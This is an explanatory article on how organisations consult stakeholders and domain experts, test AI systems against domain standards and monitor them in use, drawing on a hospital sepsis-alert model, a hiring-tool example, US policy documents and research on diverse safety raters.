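# Stakeholder consultation and domain standards in testing and monitoring AI systems

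## What the practice requires and where it came from

Before an organisation lets an artificial intelligence (AI) system make or guide decisions about people, it can ask those people and experts in the field what might go wrong, test the system against their answers, and keep checking it once it is in use. The first step is called stakeholder consultation. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, operates or uses the system, or is affected by its output. Stakeholders who are affected by the system but never use it, such as welfare applicants whose files a model scores, are called affected non-users. Domain experts, such as nurses, credit officers and social workers, have professional knowledge of the field where the system is used. Many fields also have their own agreed requirements or methods, such as those for medical devices or bank models, and these domain-specific standards provide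 some of the criteria for testing a system.

### A hospital alert for sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and in 2022 it released a revised version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Epic is the system's developer, and each hospital that uses it is a deployer.

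Epic knows more than outsiders about how it built the model, which records it used, and how the model performed in the company's own tests. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as their source for the company's internal results on the new version.

Nurses know how sepsis alerts affect a ward. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Nineteen months after the nurses' complaints, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) published a count of the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The daily number of alerts grew by 43%, even though the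 hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not check whether the alerts were right, but they pointed out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

Patients know how they felt before they arrived, what is normal for them, and how an unnecessary blood test or course of antibiotics affected them. Little of this reaches the record the software uses to compute its score. A medical regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration is far from the ward, but it can compare the files of competing manufacturers and collect reports of injury from many hospitals, which neither Epic nor a single hospital can do.

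The first version's use of antibiotics as an input shows why it matters to bring such knowledge together early. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected what staff already suspected. Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons the model did worse in outside hospitals than in Epic's own tests. A ward doctor could have spotted the problem from a list of the inputs, before anyone ran a test.

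### The Blueprint's first principle

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Executive Office of the President, 2022) is a white paper published in October 2022 by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the US president. The first of its five principles, "safe and effective systems", combines consultation, testing and monitoring. The others deal with discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint covers any automated system, with or without machine learning, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services such as health care, credit and benefits. It excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting.

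Each principle comes with a practice guide. The White House's first example for this principle is a sepsis model used at hundreds of hospitals that performed worse than its designer claimed and tired staff with false alarms.

Under the guide, developers consult the public at every stage from design to maintenance, especially before they introduce a system or change it substantially. They speak directly with the communities that the system will affect, and with experts on the subject, the sector, the setting, civil rights and privacy. They record the concerns they hear and reconsider the system in response. However, a company may keep its consultation confidential before a launch, and police and national security bodies may limit theirs. The guide has no minimum number of participants and no rule for cases where the developer thinks a concern is mistaken.

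Testing comes before deployment and follows the best practice of the domain, where there is any. Test conditions should match the conditions of use as closely as possible, including the people who will read the output and act on it. A new site may therefore need a new test. For example, to catch 60% of cases with the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each hospital system had tuned the model to its own past patients. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more alerts if it had used Michigan's.

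A test result means little without something to compare it with. The White House used the existing procedure, usually a human one, as the baseline. It said a system should match current human performance before release and should not fall below it afterwards. An organisation that has never measured how well its staff perform has no such baseline. Wong and colleagues built one from hospital records. They treated the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment when a clinician suspected sepsis, then examined how well the model identified the same patients and how long before that moment it did so.

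Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. The deployer tracks performance and harm, recalibrates or retrains the model when conditions change, and keeps a working fallback. The deployer also compares predictions with actual outcomes, not only with operators' opinions of them, and people do some checks by hand in case the automatic monitoring fails. Whoever is responsible for this work should be senior enough to order a rollback promptly.

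Under the guide, researchers, journalists, ethics boards, inspectors general and auditors should also have access to the full, deployment-ready system, and nobody should be able to revoke that access without a reasonable and verified justification. Developers and deployers should report regularly, in plain language, on the concerns people raised and how they were handled, on error rates overall and for each demographic group, and on monitoring results. Where intellectual property, law enforcement or national security prevents publication, the White House wanted the reports to go to oversight bodies and privacy or civil liberties officers.

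As a result of these steps, the organisation may decide not to deploy the system or to remove it from use. Without that option, consultation and testing could only adjust a product that would be released regardless.

### Older practice behind the principle

Little of this was new in 2022, and the White House did not claim it was. Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has required US federal agencies to publish most proposed rules and take public comments on them. The White House also pointed to community-based participatory research at the National Institutes of Health, in which the people under study help shape the research, and to participatory technology assessments at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

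The practice takes its standards and independent checks from product safety. The White House gave cars as an example. A federal agency sets vehicle safety standards and independently evaluates vehicles, while local authorities set traffic rules that suit the place, such as lower speeds near schools.

The pairing of "safe" with "effective" is familiar from American drug law, which since 1962 has required manufacturers to show both. Clinical researchers also routinely compare a new treatment with existing care, and the human baseline applies the same comparison to software. But a tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas the sepsis model needed a different threshold in each of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues examined. The volume of alerts from the model's first version also changed within weeks when the patients changed. Approval before release therefore provides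 less assurance for a predictive model than for a tablet, which makes local testing and lifelong monitoring more important.

### Legal status and the NIST framework

The Blueprint is non-binding, is not US government policy and creates no legal right, according to the legal disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this document*. Officials described it as a call to action at its release, and it contained no enforcement measures, as The Columbian reported in *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights*. The Blueprint also anticipates that some settings, such as automated health diagnosis, will need their own guidance.

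The White House took the document off its website when the administration changed in January 2025, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, and the text remains as a historical record on an archived copy of the Biden White House site. The present White House sent Congress its own framework in March 2026. Its themes, which Kim lists in *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles*, include child protection, free speech, American dominance in AI and worker training. Neither testing before release nor public consultation is among the headings. Binding requirements have to come from elsewhere, such as the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, which applies to federal agencies, or the European Union's AI Act.

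The voluntary counterpart to the Blueprint has lasted better. Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST released the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* on 26 January 2023. The framework is meant for organisations of any size in any sector, and it has four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities and applies throughout. "Map" means working out a particular system's context and risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means acting on them. Consultation belongs mostly under map, and testing under measure. NIST consulted widely on the framework itself, through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

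NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In April 2026 the agency also published a concept note for a critical infrastructure version, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework has kept its name, although a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*.

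### Errors and base rates

Every test starts from the system's intended use, meaning the task, users, population and setting it is offered for. The limits of that use can exclude many people. Epic recommends disregarding the new sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, this exclusion covered between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. The researchers left those cases out of their analysis, so the published figures describe the model's performance only on the remaining patients.

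Developers fit a model to training data, which for the sepsis model means the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They or others then measure its performance on test data, which are records not used for fitting, because a model can reproduce the peculiarities of its training data and still fail on new cases.

A sepsis alert system has one of four results for each patient. A true positive is an alert for a patient who goes on to develop sepsis, and a false positive is an alert for one who does not. A false negative is a case of sepsis without an alert, and a true negative is no alert for a patient who does not develop sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not set off an alert. The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition.

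After the exclusions, the base rate at the University of Michigan was 4.1%. At a threshold of 14, sensitivity was 60% and specificity was 83%. For 1,000 hospital visits, those rates work out roughly as follows.

| | Sepsis (41 visits) | No sepsis (959 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 true positives | 163 false positives |
| No alert | 16 false negatives | 796 true negatives |

Of the 188 visits with an alert, 25 involve sepsis. That share, about 13%, is the positive predictive value, and it is the figure a nurse experiences. It follows from the other three numbers:

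positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, nearly half of the alerts would be correct in a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, but only about one in 29 would be in a ward where 1% do. So a developer can truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity to two hospitals, and one of them may still find the alert useless. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a program that never raised an alert would be right about 96% of the Michigan visits.

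The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the unit of counting, because the model scores each patient many times. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of alerts were correct when the researchers counted by hospital stay, but only about 4% were correct when they counted every score separately. The lower figure means about 24 false alerts for each true one.

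### From concern to monitoring

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* illustrates how a clinical concern can become a testable requirement. The emergency department team's earlier attempts at a sepsis alert had produced too many false positives, and clinicians had stopped engaging with them. For the next model, the team specified in advance that the alert should catch 80% of cases and go off for no more than about 7.2% of patients without sepsis.

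The test results were mixed. At the threshold the team selected, the model beat the target for false positives but caught 76% of cases. The team kept the threshold, accepting a few more missed cases to spare the staff false alarms. Whether that was the right choice is a judgement about how much harm a missed case does compared with a needless alert. Patients, nurses and hospital managers may well differ on this, and the time to ask them is during consultation before the test.

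Monitoring checks whether the system still meets the same requirement in daily use. At Michigan in 2020, nurses complained, the hospital switched the alerts off, and the next round of testing had to begin with the nurses' concern.

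## Choosing whom to consult and drawing out their concerns

The nurses at Michigan could complain about the sepsis alerts because they received them. A job applicant scored by a model usually sees only a rejection, and may never learn that a model was involved. An organisation that waits for complaints will therefore hear mainly from users. To hear from other people, it has to seek them out. It maps the stakeholders, recruits some of them, explains the system, draws out their concerns, records what they say, and tells them what it did in response.

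### Mapping the stakeholders

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) asked the language model GPT-4 to list the stakeholders in a hypothetical case where a company replaces its human resources (HR) manager with a tool that screens job applications. Their prompt included a worked example about bank loans. GPT-4 listed 13 stakeholders. Six could shape the tool, including the company, its executives, the developers and the remaining HR staff. The other seven would be affected by the tool but not control it. They included applicants, applicants from marginalised groups, applicants' families, existing employees and labour unions.

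To keep their survey manageable, the researchers kept four of the 13: applicants, marginalised applicant groups, the developer and the company. They left out the HR staff, who might use the tool every day, and the unions. A language model can produce a long list in seconds, but somebody still has to decide whom to drop, and a deployer should record those decisions.

In this example, recruiters are users and applicants are affected non-users. Others, such as a union official or a disability charity, may speak for either group. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) give the example of algorithms that help decide where to place children in care, and want their developers to involve caseworkers, foster youth and foster families. The caseworkers are users and the families are affected non-users, while very young children need an adult to speak for them.

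People who speak for others sometimes have direct experience of their own. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people with indirect ties to AI systems. One, whom they call Katie, used to label training data for small payments. Tagging photographs of border crossings made her realise that her work might serve purposes she opposed, and she became a campaigner for data workers' rights.

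Records of past failures show why developers need to consult people other than users. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases and noted who was harmed in each. Most incidents harmed people or groups who were not interacting with the system. The most common category was harm to people's autonomy, which includes impersonation, and in all but one case this harm fell on someone other than the user. Malicious use, often with faked video or audio, contributed to 198 of the incidents. Users were most often harmed by false statements that the system presented as fact. A developer that consulted only its users would therefore probably hear far more about wrong answers than about fake videos.

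These databases underrepresent slow harms, such as the loss of a skill, which have no single date and rarely get recorded as incidents, whereas deepfakes attract reporters. Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of 639 reports about AI of all kinds, which found the opposite, that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting with the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI itself, though the methods also differed, with language models sorting the 639 reports and people sorting the 499. Neither result gives a figure that a company can apply to its own product. But a company with a hiring tool can tell from the tool's purpose that the main affected non-users are the people it scores.

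### Recruitment and sample size

Suppose a share *p* of the people whom a tool affects would run into a particular problem. If an organisation picks *n* of them independently and at random, the probability that the group includes at least one such person is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each pick misses with probability 1 − p, and the group contains nobody with the problem only if all *n* picks miss.

| Share who would meet the problem | Chance with 15 people | Chance with 60 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
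|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 54% | 95% | 59 |
| 21% | 97% | over 99.9% | 13 |

Product tests often use 15 participants because the FDA, the US medical regulator, gives that number as a practical minimum for tests of how people handle a medical device. The agency relies on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner in which 60 people tested software. Samples of 15 of them found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. But Zampa points out in a trade journal that 15 people can find 97% of problems only if each problem has about a 21% chance of occurring for each person. The most dangerous problems may be much rarer. Slides on the National Academies website suggest 45 to 90 participants for a decent chance of detecting critical errors.

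Published estimates of this kind assume that the probability of encountering a problem is known, fixed, and the same for every participant, and that finding one problem does not affect the chance of finding another. The FDA says none of these assumptions holds in practice. In a consultation, participants may also know each other and share experiences, and volunteers are not a random sample. Even someone who would encounter the problem has to foresee it and be willing to mention it. The chance of hearing about a problem can therefore be well below the figure in the table.

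Targeted recruitment can raise *p*, the proportion of people affected by the problem. Suppose 10% of applicants have a long gap in their employment, and the hiring tool would wrongly reject half of them. Across all applicants *p* is 5%, so a general sample needs 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one affected person. Among applicants with a gap *p* is 50%, and a sample of five gives a 97% chance. However, the company can target this group only if it already suspects that employment gaps matter, so it should keep some places for a general sample in case the problem is one nobody anticipated.

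Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited in this targeted way, seeking people who had faced the South Korean stereotype that graduates of universities outside Seoul are inferior. They advertised on two online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and 117 people applied. The researchers asked each applicant about their experience of the stereotype, screened them for signs of trauma, and chose 20.

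### Explaining the system

Participants need to understand what the system does before they can say what might go wrong. Tantalaki and colleagues first piloted their questions with 30 students, which exposed unclear wording, and then gave their participants a one-hour lecture. Technical language puts people off even when an agency has formally invited them, according to Georgetown Law (2025).

Technical language can also silence people who do attend a consultation. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. Black residents objected that four of the six would go to the white district. A city official replied with a long explanation of costs per square foot. Most residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan.

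People being consulted also need to know what could still change. Surveys at the time found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein doubted they would have ranked playgrounds so high if they had known that free health insurance was possible. For a hiring tool, the options might include different inputs, a lower threshold for rejection, a human check on every refusal, or no tool at all. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend starting from the problem, without assuming that AI is the solution.

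### Pay, access and confidentiality

Unpaid consultation favours people with time to spare. One woman told Arnstein that the surveyor got $3 an hour while her own washing didn't get done. Ajmani and colleagues paid $25 for an interview of about an hour. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, and promised the full amount to anyone who stopped early, so that nobody had to sit through upsetting material for the money. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Involve, a British charity that runs public consultations, suggests paying members of a local citizens' assembly about £75 a day.

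Organisers have to budget for language and disability access from the start. The EPA, the US environmental agency, lists interpreters among the possible needs of a citizens' jury. Written material needs translating too, since a participant who can follow the discussion but not the handout has to rely on someone else's summary. Disabled applicants are among the most important people to consult about a hiring tool. Some will need captions, a sign-language interpreter or documents that work with screen-reading software, and some will only be able to take part from home.

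Under the Blueprint, a company may keep its consultation private before a launch, but a strict non-disclosure agreement makes it harder for participants to represent others. A union official who cannot describe the tool to members can offer only a personal opinion. A developer could instead use short stories about an invented company, as Tantalaki and colleagues did, to discuss its tool's possible faults without revealing the product. It could then lift the remaining restrictions at launch. Participants may also need protection. Ajmani and colleagues gave interviewees pseudonyms and removed company names unless the interviewee asked them not to, because coworkers could easily have recognised some of them.

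### Comparing the methods

Involve's *How much do participatory processes cost?* advises organisers to choose the method last, once they know what they want to ask and who will make the decision. Interviews are good for finding out why something worries people, because they are private and the interviewer can follow up an unexpected answer. Ajmani and colleagues spent $300 on gift cards for their 12 participants, though transcribing and analysing interviews takes far more staff time than holding them. Twelve people are too few to show how common a concern is, and a random group of that size has only a 46% chance of including someone with a problem that affects 5% of people.

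Workshops let participants build on each other's ideas and bring disagreements into the open, for example between recruiters who want a shorter list and applicants who want their applications read fairly. But workshops favour confident speakers, and an applicant may hesitate to criticise a possible employer in person. The main costs are facilitators, a venue, access arrangements and payments to participants.

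In scenario writing, participants describe how a system might affect someone in a particular situation. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) applies the method to generative AI in the news, with both lay people and experts. A scenario can trace the steps from a fault to a harm, which testers can then try to reproduce. The method is cheap to run with many participants because they can write at home, but it suits people who write easily. Researchers also tend to keep control of the process. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews 59 studies, and participants owned the process in only five of them.

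A citizens' jury costs much more. Involve's *How much does a citizens’ jury cost?* describes 12 to 30 people who hear evidence for two to seven days and give a verdict, at a cost of £60,000 to £200,000. If the smallest juries are the cheapest, that is £5,000 to £7,000 per juror. In the OECD's international collection of cases, juries averaged 34 members, according to Česnulaitytė, and 4.1 days of meetings spread over five weeks, according to Chwalisz. About half of all deliberative processes with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. Juries are good at contested questions of value, such as whether software should ever reject an applicant without a human reading the application. They are a poor way to search for rare faults because they are small and most members have no special experience of the problem.

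Standing panels spread the cost of recruitment over many questions. Involve's *How much does a standing panel cost?* describes a pool of at least 1,000 people, from which an organisation can draw smaller groups at short notice. This helps after release, when a developer changes a model and needs opinions within days. A standing body can also be small and specialised, like Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. However, long-serving members become less like the people they represent as they learn how the systems work.

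In community-led adversarial testing, members of an affected group try to make the system fail, rather than only giving opinions about it. In the Korean study, the 20 participants had a 20-minute introduction and then 45 minutes each to draw stereotyped statements about regional graduates out of chatbots such as ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Payments came to $760, or about $15 for each success, before staff costs. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it does not show that members of the group find more faults than other testers would. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

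The participants' distress and negative feelings rose, with large effect sizes. Their regard for their own group fell, but their individual self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The team had prepared for this with a counselling psychologist, monitoring during the session, a break for breathing exercises, and free counselling afterwards. Despite the distress, 14 participants wanted more than 45 minutes, and the researchers found that protecting others gave participants a sense of agency. A company that uses this method should budget for the safeguards as well as the payments.

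### An ethical matrix for a hiring tool

Stakeholders express their concerns as stories, complaints and guesses, and the organisation has to record them in a form that testers can use. One such form is the ethical matrix, a table with stakeholders in the rows, system faults in the columns, and possible harms in the cells. Ben Mepham developed it to assess new foods, and other researchers later adapted it to data science.

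Tantalaki and colleagues built matrices for disease diagnosis and for hiring. They used ChatGPT-4 to write a short story about each of five faults in each field, then paired every story with four stakeholders, for 40 cases in total. In the hiring stories, the first fault is unrepresentative training data, because the tool learned from past employees who were mostly men from elite universities working in urban branches. The second is a poor proxy, meaning an input or label that does not measure what it stands for. The third is a model too simple for the task. The fourth is unrepresentative test data, such as data on staff from a single city office. The fifth is use outside the intended purpose.

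The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them aged 18 to 25 and studying computer science or related subjects. Each read two cases, imagined being the stakeholder, and chose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 also answered every case, and the researchers counted its answers with the students'. The percentages below are the shares of respondents who chose each harm.

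| | Unrepresentative training data | Poor proxy | Model too simple | Unrepresentative test data | Use outside purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | Lost opportunity 58% | Lost opportunity 72% | Lost service or benefit 47%; lost opportunity 42% | Lost opportunity 72% | Lost opportunity 44%; lost service or benefit 39% |
| **Marginalised applicant group** | Stereotyping 47% | Demeaning treatment 50% | Demeaning treatment 47% | Fixed categories 56%; demeaning treatment 50% | Demeaning treatment, stereotyping, erasure 33% each |
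| **Developer** | Lost opportunity, alienation, poorer wellbeing 41% each | Lost opportunity 44% | Lost opportunity 44% | More work 47% | Loss of control 56% |
| **Company** | Lost opportunity 68% | Lost service or benefit, lost opportunity 57% each | Lost opportunity 94% | Lost opportunity 61% | Lost opportunity 53% |

The table lists a harm if at least half of the answers included it. If no harm reached half, the table lists the most common one and any others within about five percentage points of it. In the top left cell, for example, the table lists lost opportunity because 11 of the 19 answers (58%) for the applicant facing a tool with unrepresentative training data included it.

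Lost opportunity is the most common harm in the hiring table. It appears even for the company, which loses good candidates when the tool rejects them. In disease diagnosis, the main harm to patients was poorer health and wellbeing, chosen in 47% to 80% of answers depending on the fault. The tables can also help people choose tests. For example, a company worried about the fourth column could compare the tool's scores for equally qualified applicants from cities and small towns.

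The majority rule leaves out minority concerns. In the top left cell, it omitted loss of control over how the tool judges the applicant, which 37% of answers also included. The researchers restored this harm in a second matrix, which adds harms that people chose more often for one fault than chance would predict. But they used a lenient significance threshold of 10%. At the customary 5%, only one of the eight combinations of field and stakeholder, in diagnosis, would have shown any difference between faults. The test also flagged "technology-facilitated violence" as a harm to developers of the hiring tool, based on two answers out of 17. The researchers acknowledge that some participants chose this harm for stories that contained no violence.

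The larger weakness is that students were guessing on behalf of other people. Many have probably applied for jobs, but few have run a recruitment department. The percentages measure how many people thought of a harm, not how likely or serious it is. A deployer can use the same layout but ask real applicants and recruiters to fill in the rows they know, and should keep the full list of answers beside the short one.

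### Arnstein's ladder

A company can recruit participants well and record everything they say, then ignore it. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give participants over the result. Her ranking is a ladder of eight rungs, grouped into three bands. The examples on the right apply it to the hiring tool.

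| Rung | Band | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Applicants' representatives run the screening process |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | They hold most of the seats on the board that approves the tool |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | They negotiate the rules of use with managers |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few hand-picked applicants sit on a committee that managers can overrule |
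| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The company surveys applicants, then decides alone |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The company tells applicants that a tool will score them |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The company coaches applicants to please the tool |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Applicants join an advisory board so that the company can advertise their support |

The same method can sit on different rungs, depending on who decides afterwards. A jury has delegated power if its verdict binds the company, but it has only been consulted if the company can ignore the verdict. The Blueprint's guide asks for consultation and leaves the decision with the developer.

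Arnstein called consultation on its own a sham, because nothing guarantees that anyone will act on what people say. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a hostile crowd to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, and counted that as participation in planning. But her example from Denver shows that consultation can change a plan. Planners there assumed that residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. Residents explained that the stores gave credit and cashed their pay cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of the classes, though nothing obliged the planners to listen.

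She acknowledged the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out obstacles such as racism and a community's lack of money or expertise. It also measures power, not knowledge, so a board with a majority of applicants could still approve a tool with a fault that none of its members would ever encounter.

Ajmani and colleagues adapted the idea to people with indirect ties to AI. Their ladder has three rungs, which people must climb in order: being informed, consenting, and having a say in the outcome. A volunteer moderator they call Sabrina could not get past the first rung. She knew that companies trained language models on her online community's posts, but she could refuse only by leaving the community.

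### Reporting back

Many people are unsure whether taking part will have any effect, as Georgetown Law observes, and hearing nothing back after a consultation confirms their doubts. Residents of the neighbourhoods Arnstein studied had answered so many surveys without result that some began to demand a fee.

A simple log is enough for most purposes. For each concern, it records which group raised it, who decided what to do, what changed or why nothing did, and which test will check the result. The log should include concerns the developer rejects, since participants are most likely to dispute those. Involve advises organisers to budget for this follow-up work separately from the event.

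The participants should get the answers before release, while they can still object. This is easy with employees or a standing panel. Job applicants are harder to reach once a vacancy closes, so the company has to ask at recruitment how to contact them later, and keep those contact details from the people who make hiring decisions.

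## What consulted communities find and whether developers act on it

A log of answered concerns is useful only if participants raise problems the developer would otherwise have missed and the developer then acts on them. There is good evidence that developers overlook some harms and that people from different groups notice different ones. There is much less evidence that consultation changes products.

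### What developers and researchers overlook

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers write down with the harms reported in the news. They started with 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and describe them in these cards. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections still contained the site's blank template. Many of the others were copies. After removing duplicates and merging similar entries, the researchers had 2,863 distinct risks.

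They then used a language model to sort three sets of risks and harms into the same categories, and checked samples by hand. The developers' risks came from the model cards. The researchers' risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms came from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025.

| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
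|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misuse, such as fraud and deepfakes | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Harm to jobs, society or the environment | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find in their own tests. Such faults account for half of the incidents, but developers rarely mentioned misuse. Researchers paid more attention to misuse, but the weight they gave to false information was about half its weight in the incidents. When developers did mention misuse, their descriptions were sometimes too vague to help a tester. In one entry, developers wrote only that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which could describe a harmless cartoon or the kind of deepfake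 used to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

The incident figures come from news reports, which tend to miss slow harms, so the researchers' interest in social harms may be justified despite the low figure in the last column. The columns also count different things, since a single mention of fraud by a developer counts as a warning, however many frauds follow.

Large companies show a similar pattern in more recent data. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined which AI risks the world's 100 largest companies acknowledge. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 46% acknowledged fraud and scams, although experts surveyed for the study gave such developers primary responsibility for both. The percentages are consistent with a group of just 13 companies, so each company would account for about eight percentage points.

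None of this shows that consultation would close the gap. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their sources leave out users and affected communities, and a panel of job applicants might have said as little about fraud as the developers did. Researchers have to consult these groups to find out whether they would notice more than developers do.

### Who notices which harms

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images alongside the prompts that produced them. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The images came from a public contest to get image generators to produce unsafe pictures, and five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each one. Of the images, 450 involved possible bias, 300 sexual content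 and 250 violence. Each of the 637 raters scored about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

The average differences between groups were modest. A randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Women would score higher than men 55% of the time, and the youngest raters would score higher than the oldest 50.3% of the time. Agreement was low overall, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

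Broad categories also hid some of the differences. For each group, the researchers divided the level of agreement among its members by their level of agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest raters overall, but about 1.4 for young Black raters. A developer that recruits "young people" and "Black people" as separate categories could therefore miss a view shared by people who belong to both. Because members of the same group often disagree, one person cannot represent the whole group.

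An ordinary safety check may use only three to five raters per image, so the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed as safe. That is only 5% to 6% of the images, but it could mean a large number of pictures for a popular image generator.

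*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25% of the images were safe according to most trained raters but unsafe according to the diverse group. Disagreement was highest for stereotypes. One woman, for example, objected to a provocative picture of a secretary and wrote that a secretary "does not have to be a woman". Automatic filters did not make up for the difference, since the trained raters and two widely available filters all passed the same 307 of the 450 bias images.

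Trained raters were sometimes the stricter group. They marked some violent images as unsafe that the diverse raters considered safe, and in an earlier dataset of text conversations they were stricter than the public overall. A developer that replaced its trained raters with members of the public would therefore gain some warnings but lose others.

The 25% figure does not apply to everyday images, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier judges. The five trained raters had unanimously called 44% of the images in the full contest collection unsafe, compared with 5.5% of those in the sample. The team also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so it could not tell whether their training or their backgrounds explained the difference. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that raters also differ in how they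 use scales, with some using only the ends and others clustering around a few scores. They propose checking whether a rater gives higher scores to images that other people also consider worse, before treating a high average as a sign of greater sensitivity.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, matched raters to harms more closely than DIVE, where the raters were not necessarily the people an image might insult. They paid people to provoke a language model into hate speech or stereotypes about a particular gender or race, then had other participants judge the conversations. Members of the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of the conversations they judged, against 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. These separate figures are a better guide than the paper's combined ones, because it gives the outsiders'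 combined rate as 39% in one place and 30% in another.

Members of the targeted group also marked indirect references and "positive" stereotypes as violations more often than outsiders did. Outsiders appeared more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement.

However, members of the targeted group were not significantly better than outsiders at provoking the model. Exercises like the South Korean one cannot test for this difference because they have no outsiders for comparison. If the result holds more widely, a company with a small budget for this work should prioritize hiring affected people to judge the output over hiring them to write the attacks.

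### Language models as stand-ins

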